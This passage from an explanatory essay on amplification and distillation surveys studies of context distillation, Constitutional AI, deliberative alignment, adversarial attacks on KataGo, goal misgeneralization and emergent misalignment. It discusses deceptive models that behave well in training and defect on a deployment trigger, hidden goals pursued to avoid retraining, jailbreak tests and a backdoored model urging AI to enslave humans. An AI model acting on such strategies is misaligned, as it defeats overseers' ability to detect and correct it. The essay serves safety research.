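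Amplification makes the requirement stricter. Christiano asked what it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within 1 + ε times the human's, and suggested that in a tree of N consultations ε might have to be as small as 1/N. The tree for one transit question had 19,531 consultations. If each could multiply the probability of a bad outcome by 1.001, the increases could compound to a factor of about 300 million. With ε = 1/19,531, the combined factor stays below 2.8.

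Evan Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the imitator a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this after Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which can still select a model with its own goals. He still thought most of the danger lies in the ways real training differs from this ideal. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking how well they agree. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process are likely to behave very similarly, so they might all make the same bad choice and the imitator would see no reason to ask.

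### Whether a good copy of a person is safe anyway

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitating humans is probably safe even without this machinery. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person, so training a strong learning algorithm to be indistinguishable from people moves it away from such behavior.

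Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion, including Christiano's reason for expecting treacherous models at all. He argued that a predictor looking for simple explanations might consider a world in which intelligent beings broadcast exactly the data it has seen, so that they can later slip in a harmful "mistake." Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world out of a range of important and exploitable worlds, so a model that picks from the same range directly, without the beings, would be simpler and explain the data equally well. They note that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

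Yudkowsky argues that good prediction requires deciding what to pay attention to, and that the part of the model making these decisions might seize outside resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would never have seen its choices affect anything outside the computation. The simplest view of its own situation would therefore not include the outside world, so it would have no reason to look for a way to reach that world.

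If they are right, treacherous models are rare and Kosoy's ratio is small. Their main argument still faces the difficulty with averages. An imitator that behaved like a person in all but one answer out of a million would have an excess loss of about 10⁻⁶ nats, so only that one answer would make it easy to tell from a person. The argument also relies on what humans have and haven't done, but in amplification the student learns to imitate a person working with thousands of copies of a model, and there is no historical record of how such a system behaves.

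## Language models trained on their own slower or better-informed answers

The bounds on imitation don't show how well real students copy their teachers. Developers of language models have been finding out since about 2021. The teacher is usually the same model given help, such as a long prompt, written rules or time to reason before answering. Developers record the answers the model gives with this help, then train it to give the same answers without the help. Each of these methods is a single round of amplification and distillation, and they differ in the kind of help they remove.

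| Method | What the teacher had | What the student loses |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | A long prompt of sample conversations | The prompt |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | Written principles and several drafts | The principles and the drafts |
| System 2 distillation | Intermediate text, several calls and often a vote | Everything except the question |
| Deliberative alignment | The text of the relevant safety policy | The policy text, but not the reasoning |

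### Moving a prompt into the weights

Askell and colleagues (2021), at Anthropic, described context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They found that a plain language model behaved much more like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant if its input began with 14 sample conversations. The prompt ran to about 4,600 words and left less room for the user's text. To remove it, they trained a copy of the model to minimize

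KL(p₀(X | C), p_θ(X)),

where C is the prompt, X is a piece of text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. The copy reads X without C and learns to give each next word the probability that the original gave it with C in front. On their tests, the copy did about as well as the prompted model.

This is an easy case for distillation because C was the same for every X. The student could learn C's effect into its weights once and then apply it to every X without needing C.

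Bai and colleagues (2022) amplified a model through criticism of its own answers in *Constitutional AI*. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests meant to provoke harmful answers. The first stage then ran as follows:

1. The model answers the request, often harmfully.
2. A prompt asks it to criticize the answer in light of a written principle, drawn at random from a short list.
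3. Another prompt asks it to rewrite the answer accordingly.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles.
5. Training pairs the original request with the revised answer and leaves out the principles, the criticism and the earlier drafts.

In a second stage, a model judged which of two answers better followed the principles, and training reinforced the preferred kind, so this stage trained by approval instead of copying.

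Harmlessness scores rose with the number of revisions. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a rewrite without any criticism first. Small models did worse without that step, but skipping it made no noticeable difference for large models, so their improvement apparently didn't depend on the written criticism.

### Reasoning compressed into a direct answer

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, borrowed their terms from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. They call a language model's answer System 1 if the model produces it directly and System 2 if the model first writes intermediate text, perhaps over several calls.

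"Distilling System 2 into System 1" ran slow methods with Llama-2-70B-chat on questions without known answers, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give the final answers directly. Because some of those answers were wrong, it filtered them by consistency. For example, it sampled eight answers and kept the majority answer, or changed the order of a question's options and discarded the question if the answer changed.

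One of the slow methods, Branch-Solve-Merge, resembles the work of assistants. To decide which of two replies to a user is better, the model lists criteria for that request, scores each reply on each criterion separately, and averages the scores. This takes five to six times as much computation as judging directly. The student generated only four tokens, yet it agreed with human experts more often than its teacher did in all eight categories of MT-bench, a test of general assistant conversations. Agreement rose from 61.7 to 77.0 percent in mathematics and from 63.1 to 70.8 percent in writing. The training questions came from a different collection, so this is some evidence that the skill carried over to new questions.

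A student trained this way can beat its teacher because the filter removes many of the teacher's inconsistent answers. On a toy task, joining the last letters of some words, the model got 30.0 percent right when it answered directly and 44.5 percent when it first rephrased the question in a separate call. The student got 98.0 percent right with the filter and 87.5 percent without it. However, Yu and colleagues drew its 200 training examples and its test examples from the same 1,200 words and the same simple rule, so the student only had to learn a narrow task.

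Another slow method is more relevant to alignment because it targets sycophancy. In System 2 Attention, the model first rewrites the question to remove any opinion the user has mentioned, then answers the rewritten version. The student sees the original question, so it has to learn to disregard the opinion. After training on 6,668 unlabeled questions, the student resisted biased questions about as well as the two-step method and used fewer tokens.

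The method failed on grade-school math problems. Yu and colleagues had the model reason step by step, took a majority vote among ten attempts, and trained on 7,461 questions paired with the majority answers. About 57 percent of these answers were correct. The student performed poorly with every sampling method they tried.

### Missing steps and missing information

The math result is an example of a capacity gap, as is the small network's failure to learn to multiply large integers in one call. A student that can't fit the computation into its fixed number of layers will instead learn whatever shortcut matches the most answers.

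Suppose the transit office does a long calculation and recommends rail when the cost per passenger falls below some limit. In 90 percent of the training questions, its recommendation happens to be rail for cities above 500,000 people and buses for the rest. A student that can't do the calculation can still agree with the office 90 percent of the time by looking only at population. It will then consistently get small dense cities and large sprawling ones wrong.

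An information gap has a different effect. Suppose that for every ferry question the office phones the harbor master to ask whether the water is deep enough, then answers yes or no without qualification. The water is deep enough in 70 percent of harbors, and nothing in the question indicates which ones. A student trained on those answers gets the lowest loss, an average of 0.61 nats, by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. Its answers will be as unqualified as the office's, but if it samples from those probabilities, it will be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time.

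The student would do better to say that it doesn't know, but training discourages this because the office never gives that answer. If the student admitted ignorance on half the ferry questions and kept its other answers in the same proportions, its loss would rise by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. So copying a better-informed teacher teaches a model to guess confidently. The office could avoid the problem by recording "ask the harbor master" as its answer.

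In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of training answers it didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar answers slowly, and as it learned more of them, its tendency to make up facts rose in proportion.

Whether missing information harms the student therefore depends on the kind of information. The student can memorize a prompt or policy that stays the same across questions, and it can do without information that it could work out from the question itself. But training cannot teach it information that varies between questions and can't be worked out from them, such as the depth of a particular harbor.

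Students also differ from their teachers when neither gap applies. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues trained image classifiers to copy other classifiers, including some with the same architecture, which could in principle have matched their teachers exactly. Large disagreements often remained, mainly because optimization failed to find the matching solution. Matching the teacher more closely didn't always make the student more accurate. Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) later found, on images and text, that students systematically exaggerate their teachers' confidence levels.

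A student image classifier that disagrees with its teacher but is more accurate is an improvement, but nobody could tell whether a student's disagreement with an amplified overseer was one. Context distillation may suffer less from failed optimization, because the student starts as the same network as the teacher.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) announced a method for aligning the company's o-series reasoning models. The method combines context distillation with long reasoning. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes how it resembles and differs from Constitutional AI. Both methods start from rules that people wrote, but in deliberative alignment the student still reasons before it answers and learns to recall the rules as it does so. The student is therefore slower than the fast policy in Christiano's scheme.

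Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They give it a request and OpenAI's policy for that kind of request, for example on self-harm or illicit behavior, and ask it to cite the relevant passages as it reasons. A judge model that also has the policy rates each result several times, and they use the lowest rating because any one rating might miss a problem. They then delete the policy from the input and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. During later reinforcement learning, the judge rates new answers without seeing the reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning directly might encourage the model to reason deceptively.

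Distillation avoids two practical problems. The detailed policies are 5,000 to 10,000 tokens each and together don't fit into the model's input. Reading pages of rules would also slow down responses to the many harmless requests.

One test measures how well each model resists the strongest tenth of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-4o scored 0.37 out of 1, o1-preview 0.66 and o1 0.88. All o-series models were trained with the copying stage, but only o1 and o3-mini were also trained with the judge's reward. These models differ in other ways too, so Guan and colleagues also trained versions of a smaller model with only one of the two stages. Each stage alone gave intermediate results, and the two together did better.

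They also report that the trained model followed the policies more reliably than a model without safety training that had them in its prompt. The teacher had received the detailed policy for the right category, whereas the prompted model received summaries of all the policies, since nobody knows in advance what a user will ask. The comparison therefore shows that distillation beat the practical alternative, but it leaves open how much of the teacher's behavior the student kept.

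A memorized policy can also go out of date. OpenAI changed its guidelines for responding to people at risk of self-harm between the releases of o1-preview and o1. Under the new guidelines, o1-preview followed the prescribed style 1 percent of the time and o1 followed it 92 percent of the time. Updating a memorized policy requires retraining the model, whereas updating a policy in a prompt only requires editing the text.

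### The gap when the student is a different model

Guan and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had each of seven open reasoning models teach each of six smaller or less capable ones. Six of the seven teachers had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The researchers gave each teacher the safety policies, kept the answers that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the students on those answers with the policies removed.

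The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. For example, here are the results for one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that the student answered unsafely, and the last gives its accuracy on grade-school math.

| Teacher | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Math |
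|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 24.8 | 29.7 | not reported |
| Qwen-based, 1.5 billion parameters | 18.8 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-based, 7 billion parameters | 24.6 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-based, 8 billion parameters | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.6 | 43.1 |

The smallest teacher produced the safest student, but that student had trouble with arithmetic word problems. It may be safer partly because it became worse at answering questions in general, including harmful ones. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the student was no safer on WildJailbreak than before.

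Pathmanathan and Huang trace the remaining unsafe answers to the student's original version. They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt and found many prompts where the first answer was unsafe but most of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers tended to be ones that the original model also gave high probability to, and the student's internal representations of them were closer to the original's. Picking the answer out of eight whose representation was least similar to the original's reduced unsafe answers by 28 to 35 percent on average, depending on the benchmark, while picking at random had almost no effect. After reinforcement learning, the same selection method still removed 22 to 48 percent of unsafe answers.

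This fits the idea that distillation adds a new way of answering without removing the old one, so the model sometimes still answers the old way. But the evidence is correlational, since an answer that complies with a harmful request will naturally resemble the output of the old model, which complied with more of them. Using a second measure of closeness, based on word probabilities, reduced unsafe answers before reinforcement learning but increased them on two of the three benchmarks afterward. The repair also loses some of the efficiency gained by distillation, because it needs eight answers and a copy of the old model to produce one reply.

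Training did make the student safer against an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 18 percent of the requests, down from 68 percent. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B improved less, from 88 to 68 percent.

### Whose answers to copy

If the student's old habits are hard to remove, it might be better to train on safe answers that the student could have written itself. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this on reasoning models whose earlier training had made them less safe. They put a short instruction before each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt was harmful and the model should refuse. They kept the answers that a safety classifier accepted, removed the instruction, and trained the model on the results. For harmless prompts, they had the model answer without the instruction.

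The teacher here is the student with one extra piece of information, that the request is harmful. The student can usually infer this from the request, so the information gap does little damage.

The argument for using the student's own answers is mathematical. Let *p* be the student's distribution over answers to a prompt, α the probability that the classifier accepts one of them, and *p*⁺ the distribution of the accepted answers. For any distribution *r* that contains only acceptable answers,

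KL(r, p) = −ln α + KL(r, p⁺).

The first term is the same for every *r*, and the second is zero only if *r* equals *p*⁺. So the smallest change that makes the student safe keeps its own acceptable answers in their existing proportions. If the student answers safely 20 percent of the time, that change measures −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats, and switching to answers in another model's style is a larger change. The instruction to refuse distorts the proportions somewhat, so on harmful prompts the advantage over an outside teacher isn't guaranteed.

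The method hardly works without the instruction. For comparison, Lee, Park and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt without it and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely 80 percent of the time passes about a third of the time, while one it handles safely 20 percent of the time passes about three times in 10,000. The training set therefore consists mostly of prompts the model already handles safely. With Qwen3-8B, a score that averages harmful answers on three benchmarks with refusals of harmless questions (lower is better) rose from 19.6 to 21.3. With the instruction, it fell to 4.5, and average accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 76.1 to 78.4 percent.

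The method had the best safety score in six of seven settings. In the seventh, an approach that used a larger teacher did better, scoring 13.6 against 19.1 (lower is safer), but its student lost about three points of reasoning accuracy.

In another experiment, two models of similar size from different families swapped training data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B became 14.3 points safer when trained on Qwen3-1.7B's answers, compared with 8.0 points when trained on its own. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's answers. Training on another model's answers can therefore make a student safer than training on its own, but can also badly damage its other abilities. Later work on distillation between different models examines what else transfers to the student.

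Lee, Park and colleagues also trained models on the refusals with the reasoning removed. The safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model worsened from 29.5 to 44.4, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 19.1 to 33.7. These two models seem to have needed the reasoning. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was slightly safer without it, so the capacity gap doesn't explain all of these results.

### Reasoning that is settled in its first sentence

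A student that writes out long reasoning may have learned to produce text that looks like deliberation without using it to decide anything. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) provides some evidence against this. The researchers gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open models, sampled five chains of reasoning for each prompt, and then sampled five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain were much more alike than answers to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning influences whether a model refuses.

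They then took 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is also one of the teachers in Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused or complied. For a request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 attempts when its reasoning opened with "someone is asking me how". It complied almost every time when the reasoning began with a nearly identical opening, "trying to figure out how someone might" do it. The same openings had similar effects on a second model that learned from the same teacher.

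GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that went through deliberative alignment, settled on an answer more gradually than the distilled model. This suggests that the distilled model learned the form of its teacher's deliberation but only part of its function. But the two models differ in much more than distillation. DeepSeek documents no safety training for its distilled models, while GPT-OSS-20B had both a copying stage and reinforcement learning aimed at safety. The 32 prompts were also chosen because their outcomes varied, so they don't show how often the first sentence determines the response to an ordinary request. The opening sentence might also matter for a sensible reason, since one version treats the question as a stranger's request and the other treats it as the model's own project.

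### How narrow the successes are

One round of this training has worked for following a fixed prompt, judging which of two replies is better, and refusing harmful requests. In the safety experiments, success mostly meant that a classifier accepted the answer to a single message. Pathmanathan and Huang used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter the training answers, reward the student and score the final tests. Lee, Park and colleagues also used it to filter and score harmful answers. If the classifier misses some kind of harmful answer, the student can learn to give such answers from the training data and still score well. Guan and colleagues had human reviewers check their jailbreak results, and the reviewers agreed with the automatic grades.

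Refusals are also unusually easy to copy. The policy fits on a few pages and is the same for everyone, and a reader can check a refusal in seconds. The transit official's judgment about how much a night bus is worth has none of these advantages. Apollo Research and OpenAI have since applied deliberative alignment to scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing, and that required tests in situations unlike those in training.

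## Behavior on inputs the training never covered

A student can match its overseer on every training question and still have learned a different rule. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions and seven are in the training set. A student that matches the overseer on all seven could answer the other three in 2³ = 8 ways, all equally consistent with the training data. With a thousand unseen questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. The data rule out many policies but leave more than one, so they *underdetermine* the policy.

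Many rules can fit the same training examples, and the one a network learns depends on its design, its starting weights, and which rules it learns most easily. This usually helps the student model handle new inputs. A student that has learned addition from examples will probably add new numbers correctly, although countless strange functions also fit the examples. But the rule a network learns most easily may not be the one the overseer intended.

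Suppose every plan in the transit office's training pool had an honest passenger forecast. One student learns to accept forecasts. Another learns to check them against the city's population, as the office does. A third develops the goal of controlling the ticketing system, and it gives the office's answers because other answers would get it retrained. All three have the same training loss. When a plan with an inflated forecast first appears, the first student accepts it, which is a benign mistake. The third student is inner misaligned. The training data don't fully determine either student's policy, but the third student's policy includes a goal and the skill to pursue it.

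### Guarantees that hold only on average

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, analyzed the version of IDA in which the student copies the overseer, which he calls imitative amplification. With infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time, the student would predict the overseer perfectly on all possible inputs and become what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people who consult each other. So even a convincing argument that HCH is trustworthy wouldn't apply directly to a student trained on a million questions. Hubinger compares two variants that would both become HCH under these ideal conditions. In one, the overseer inspects the student from time to time, and in the other, the student also trains to pass the inspection. With finite data, the two could behave quite differently.

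Hubinger (2019) points out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that penalizing unacceptable behavior in the loss guarantees acceptable behavior only on average, and only if the inputs after release come from the same distribution as the training inputs. His standard for "acceptable" behavior allows honest mistakes and even doing nothing useful.

Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on all *t* training inputs, its failures are independent, and we initially considered every failure rate equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in the next *d* inputs is then *d*/(*t* + *d* + 1). After a million training inputs without a failure, this is about 1 percent for the next 10,000 inputs and 50 percent for the next million.

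A model whose goal is to misbehave after release is hardly worse than one that misbehaves by chance, as long as it can't tell training from deployment. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of getting through training. If it gets through *t* training inputs, the chance that it misbehaves during the next *d* inputs is *d*/(*t* + *d*).

Once the model can tell training inputs from deployment inputs, the calculation no longer applies. A model that reads web pages, for instance, could find the date and behave well until a certain year. Hubinger also worries that a model's capabilities may carry over to new inputs when its objective does not, so that it competently pursues the wrong goal.

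### Whether the dangerous part must show up in training

In 2018, Christiano gave a reason for optimism that applies only to malign failures, in which a model does something actively bad. He argued that a model has to use its intelligence to fail this way, and that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, can build intelligence only into parts that do something on training inputs. A malign failure must therefore involve parts that also work during training, under conditions that happen not to cause trouble there. In some sense, the model must even be checking for those conditions during training. Inspectors could then study how the model processes its training data, which is much easier than searching through all possible inputs.

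Christiano illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve math problems and test only their answers. The aliens might conclude that humans always solve problems faithfully. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape. Christiano called the example exotic, but he expected messier versions of it in practice. He also warned that the reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong.

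*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes another of his examples, which shows how little an inspector might see. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Testers can't construct that input without factoring the number, but someone may publish the factors after the model's release.

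This model would multiply, compare and plan using abilities that ordinary questions exercise, so Christiano's premise holds. But the only sign of danger during training would be a comparison that always fails and never changes the answer. An inspector would have to notice this comparison and work out its purpose. However, the example doesn't explain why gradient descent would build such a switch when it improves no training answer. The switch would more likely arise from a general ability to plan, in which case there might be no separate part to find.

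### A Go program that loses to a bad Go player

Go programs allow a test on a real distilled network. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns the way AlphaZero does, and even without search it plays at the level of a top-100 European player.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights, and it could only make legal moves. It learned from games against KataGo instead of against itself, starting with early, weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones that searched longer.

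The first successful adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It scattered stones through KataGo's territory and induced it to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game. Under the rules KataGo was trained with, it then got no points for territory containing enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its final move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5 percent, with an average predicted margin of about 134 points, but it lost by 86 points one move later.

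Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a rule that kept KataGo from passing until passing couldn't change the result. The adversary then lost every game. They repeated the attack against the defended program, with about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's training had used, and found a second trick that didn't involve passing.

In the second attack, called *cyclic*, the adversary makes a small living group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A group in Go dies when the opponent fills its last *liberty*, an empty point next to one of its stones. A human player would see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo plays elsewhere. Its estimated winning chance stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the defended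 KataGo playing without search. Amateurs beat the same adversary, so it didn't win by playing good Go.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighboring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone. A stone that has one liberty and receives a count of three from the east would pass four to the west. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but on a ring, the total can travel all the way around, so that the same liberties are counted again.

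If Wu is right, KataGo learned a rule that gives the same answers as correct counting in nearly all the positions it met in training. It trained by playing itself, and neither side knew how to exploit a ring. Wang and colleagues also found that versions of KataGo from the same training run, all trained on ordinary self-play, had different weaknesses in very unusual play. An adversary trained against an early version did poorly against later ones.

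People can copy the trick without a program's help. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server in more than 90 percent of games. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. For comparison, in 2026 the leading professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat KataGo by two games to one in a match where he started with two extra stones, apparently without using such a trick. According to Wang and colleagues, other people have since used the cyclic attack to beat several strong programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

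KataGo's failure was benign by the definition used so far. Nothing suggests that the network was aiming at anything except winning, and the adversary supplied all the hostile intent. The failure therefore doesn't refute Christiano, whose argument excludes benign failures, but it does show that a flawed part can work in every training game without the flaw being visible. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in the network's 26th layer that reacted differently to a position with a ring and to the same position with one stone changed. That comparison required a position with a ring, which they had because the attack had already succeeded.

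### Why searching longer helped only in part

The pass trick stopped working once KataGo searched about 32 positions, or *visits*, per move. The cyclic attack still won 97 percent of games against the undefended program at 4,096 visits, 82 percent at 1 million and 72 percent at 10 million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

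This difference probably depends on how soon the search reaches the end of the game. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the rules then give the true score, so even a short search can find a loss that the network failed to predict. Capturing a ring of stones takes many moves, and until the search reaches the capture, it relies on the same network's estimates of who is winning and which moves are worth trying.

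Suppose the danger becomes visible only after the adversary has played five quiet moves around the ring. Suppose also that the network gives each of these moves a probability of only 10 percent and rates the position the same whatever the adversary does. Because the ratings are equal, tree search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities, so about one visit in 100,000 would follow all five moves. A search of 4,096 visits would almost certainly miss the sequence, while one of 10 million would follow it about 100 times. As the game goes on, fewer quiet moves remain and even a short search finds the capture, but by then it may be too late to save the ring.

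An amplified overseer whose assistants are copies of one model has the same weakness. If no copy checks whether a forecast is inflated, the official can consult ten thousand of them and still approve the plan.

### Three ways of defending the programs

KataGo's developers began adding positions with rings to its training in December 2022. At first, only 0.08 percent of its practice games started from such positions, but that was enough for KataGo to defeat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

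In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against versions of KataGo that had been trained on many more rings. They then tried their own defense, nine rounds of training an adversary and the program in turn to beat each other. Finally, to test whether the convolutional network's neighbor-by-neighbor design caused the weakness, they replaced it with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can draw information directly from every other point.

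The table shows the results of the cyclic attack against each defense. One figure for KataGo's December 2023 version comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. Attackers differ between programs, so the rates don't fall steadily as KataGo's training improves.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
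| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defense worked against the attacks it had trained on but failed against a newly trained attacker. After the nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries. A separate adversary, which had never met the program's earlier versions and was trained with less than 5 percent of the program's training computation, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. Its attack also used a ring. It won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did make the program harder to beat.

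To a human player, these rings are variations on one idea and no harder to defend against than the first, but the programs handled them almost as separate problems. Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of weakness in KataGo's December 2023 version, which sometimes gave away two stones to set up a one-stone recapture that was illegal under a rule against repeating positions. An adversary that set up this situation won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, even though the network had trained under that rule and its input marked illegal moves.

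The transformer result suggests that the neighbor-by-neighbor explanation is at best incomplete. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only an opponent with the same habits, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer. The earlier proposal to train several networks and ask a person whenever they disagree would have given no warning here, because networks with different designs made the same mistake.

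*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In a test on 24 games from the original attack, the network reduced the probability that the attack succeeds from 70 to 24 percent. Both this network and the one it was compared with had learned from a million human games instead of self-play. The test also used an existing attack, and other defenses had already handled existing attacks well.

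### Skills that carry over when the goal does not

In KataGo's case, the goal was fine but the competence failed. Researchers have also produced game-playing agents that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and avoids monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles and monsters skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

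Getting the coin and going to the far end earned the same reward in every training level. The agent's behavior is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model keeps its skills on new inputs but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one. The parts that steer the agent to the right were active in every training level, as Christiano's argument requires. But watching the agent in those levels would not have revealed which goal it had, because it would have behaved the same way with either one. Someone would have had to find out which features of the screen the steering depended on.

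*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) gives a milder example from Gopher, a DeepMind language model. The researchers prompted Gopher with examples of an assistant that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Each example had two unknowns. When an expression had none, Gopher often asked a redundant question, such as what 6 was. The examples were consistent both with asking only for needed values and with always asking a question.

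These cases are now mostly of historical interest, and none did any harm. Gopher's question was a benign mistake. The CoinRun agent is closer to a malign failure, because it skillfully reached something its trainers didn't want. But it may have learned little more than to move right, and it didn't model whether anyone would object.

### Training on bad code and getting bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a change in language models that looks much more like malice. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans,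 and others gave harmful advice. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was about 6 percent.

One explanation is that the examples fit both an assistant that writes insecure code and one that is generally willing to hurt its users. A control experiment supports this. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code did not produce a broadly misaligned model. The misaligned model had apparently learned about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

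In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and almost none without it, so anyone who tested it without the marker would have considered it safe. This is a mild form of Hubinger's conditional defection, except that the researchers put the condition into the data, rather than the model working out when it would be convenient to misbehave.

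The version that *Nature* published in January 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models. The models were answering questions, and most of their answers are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could act. Still, the answers are hard to explain as incompetence, because the advice was coherent and harmful and the model hadn't become generally confused.

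These results also help test the argument from exercised circuits. The model's ability to write speeches about enslaving humans came from pretraining on internet text, which includes the words of many villains, and not from the 6,000 code samples. Fine-tuning on those samples only made the model use that ability more often. So Christiano's claim holds if "training" includes everything the model has ever trained on. For a student that starts as a pretrained language model, that includes far more than the overseer's answers.

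OpenAI researchers found direct evidence of such a part in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that grew stronger after this kind of training, and strengthening or weakening it made the model more or less misaligned. On ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This supports Christiano's hope that inspectors can find the dangerous part in the way a model handles its training data. But the researchers found the pattern by comparing the original models with versions they already knew were misaligned. An overseer inspecting a new student would have to recognize it without first seeing the bad behavior.

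### A stress test of training against scheming

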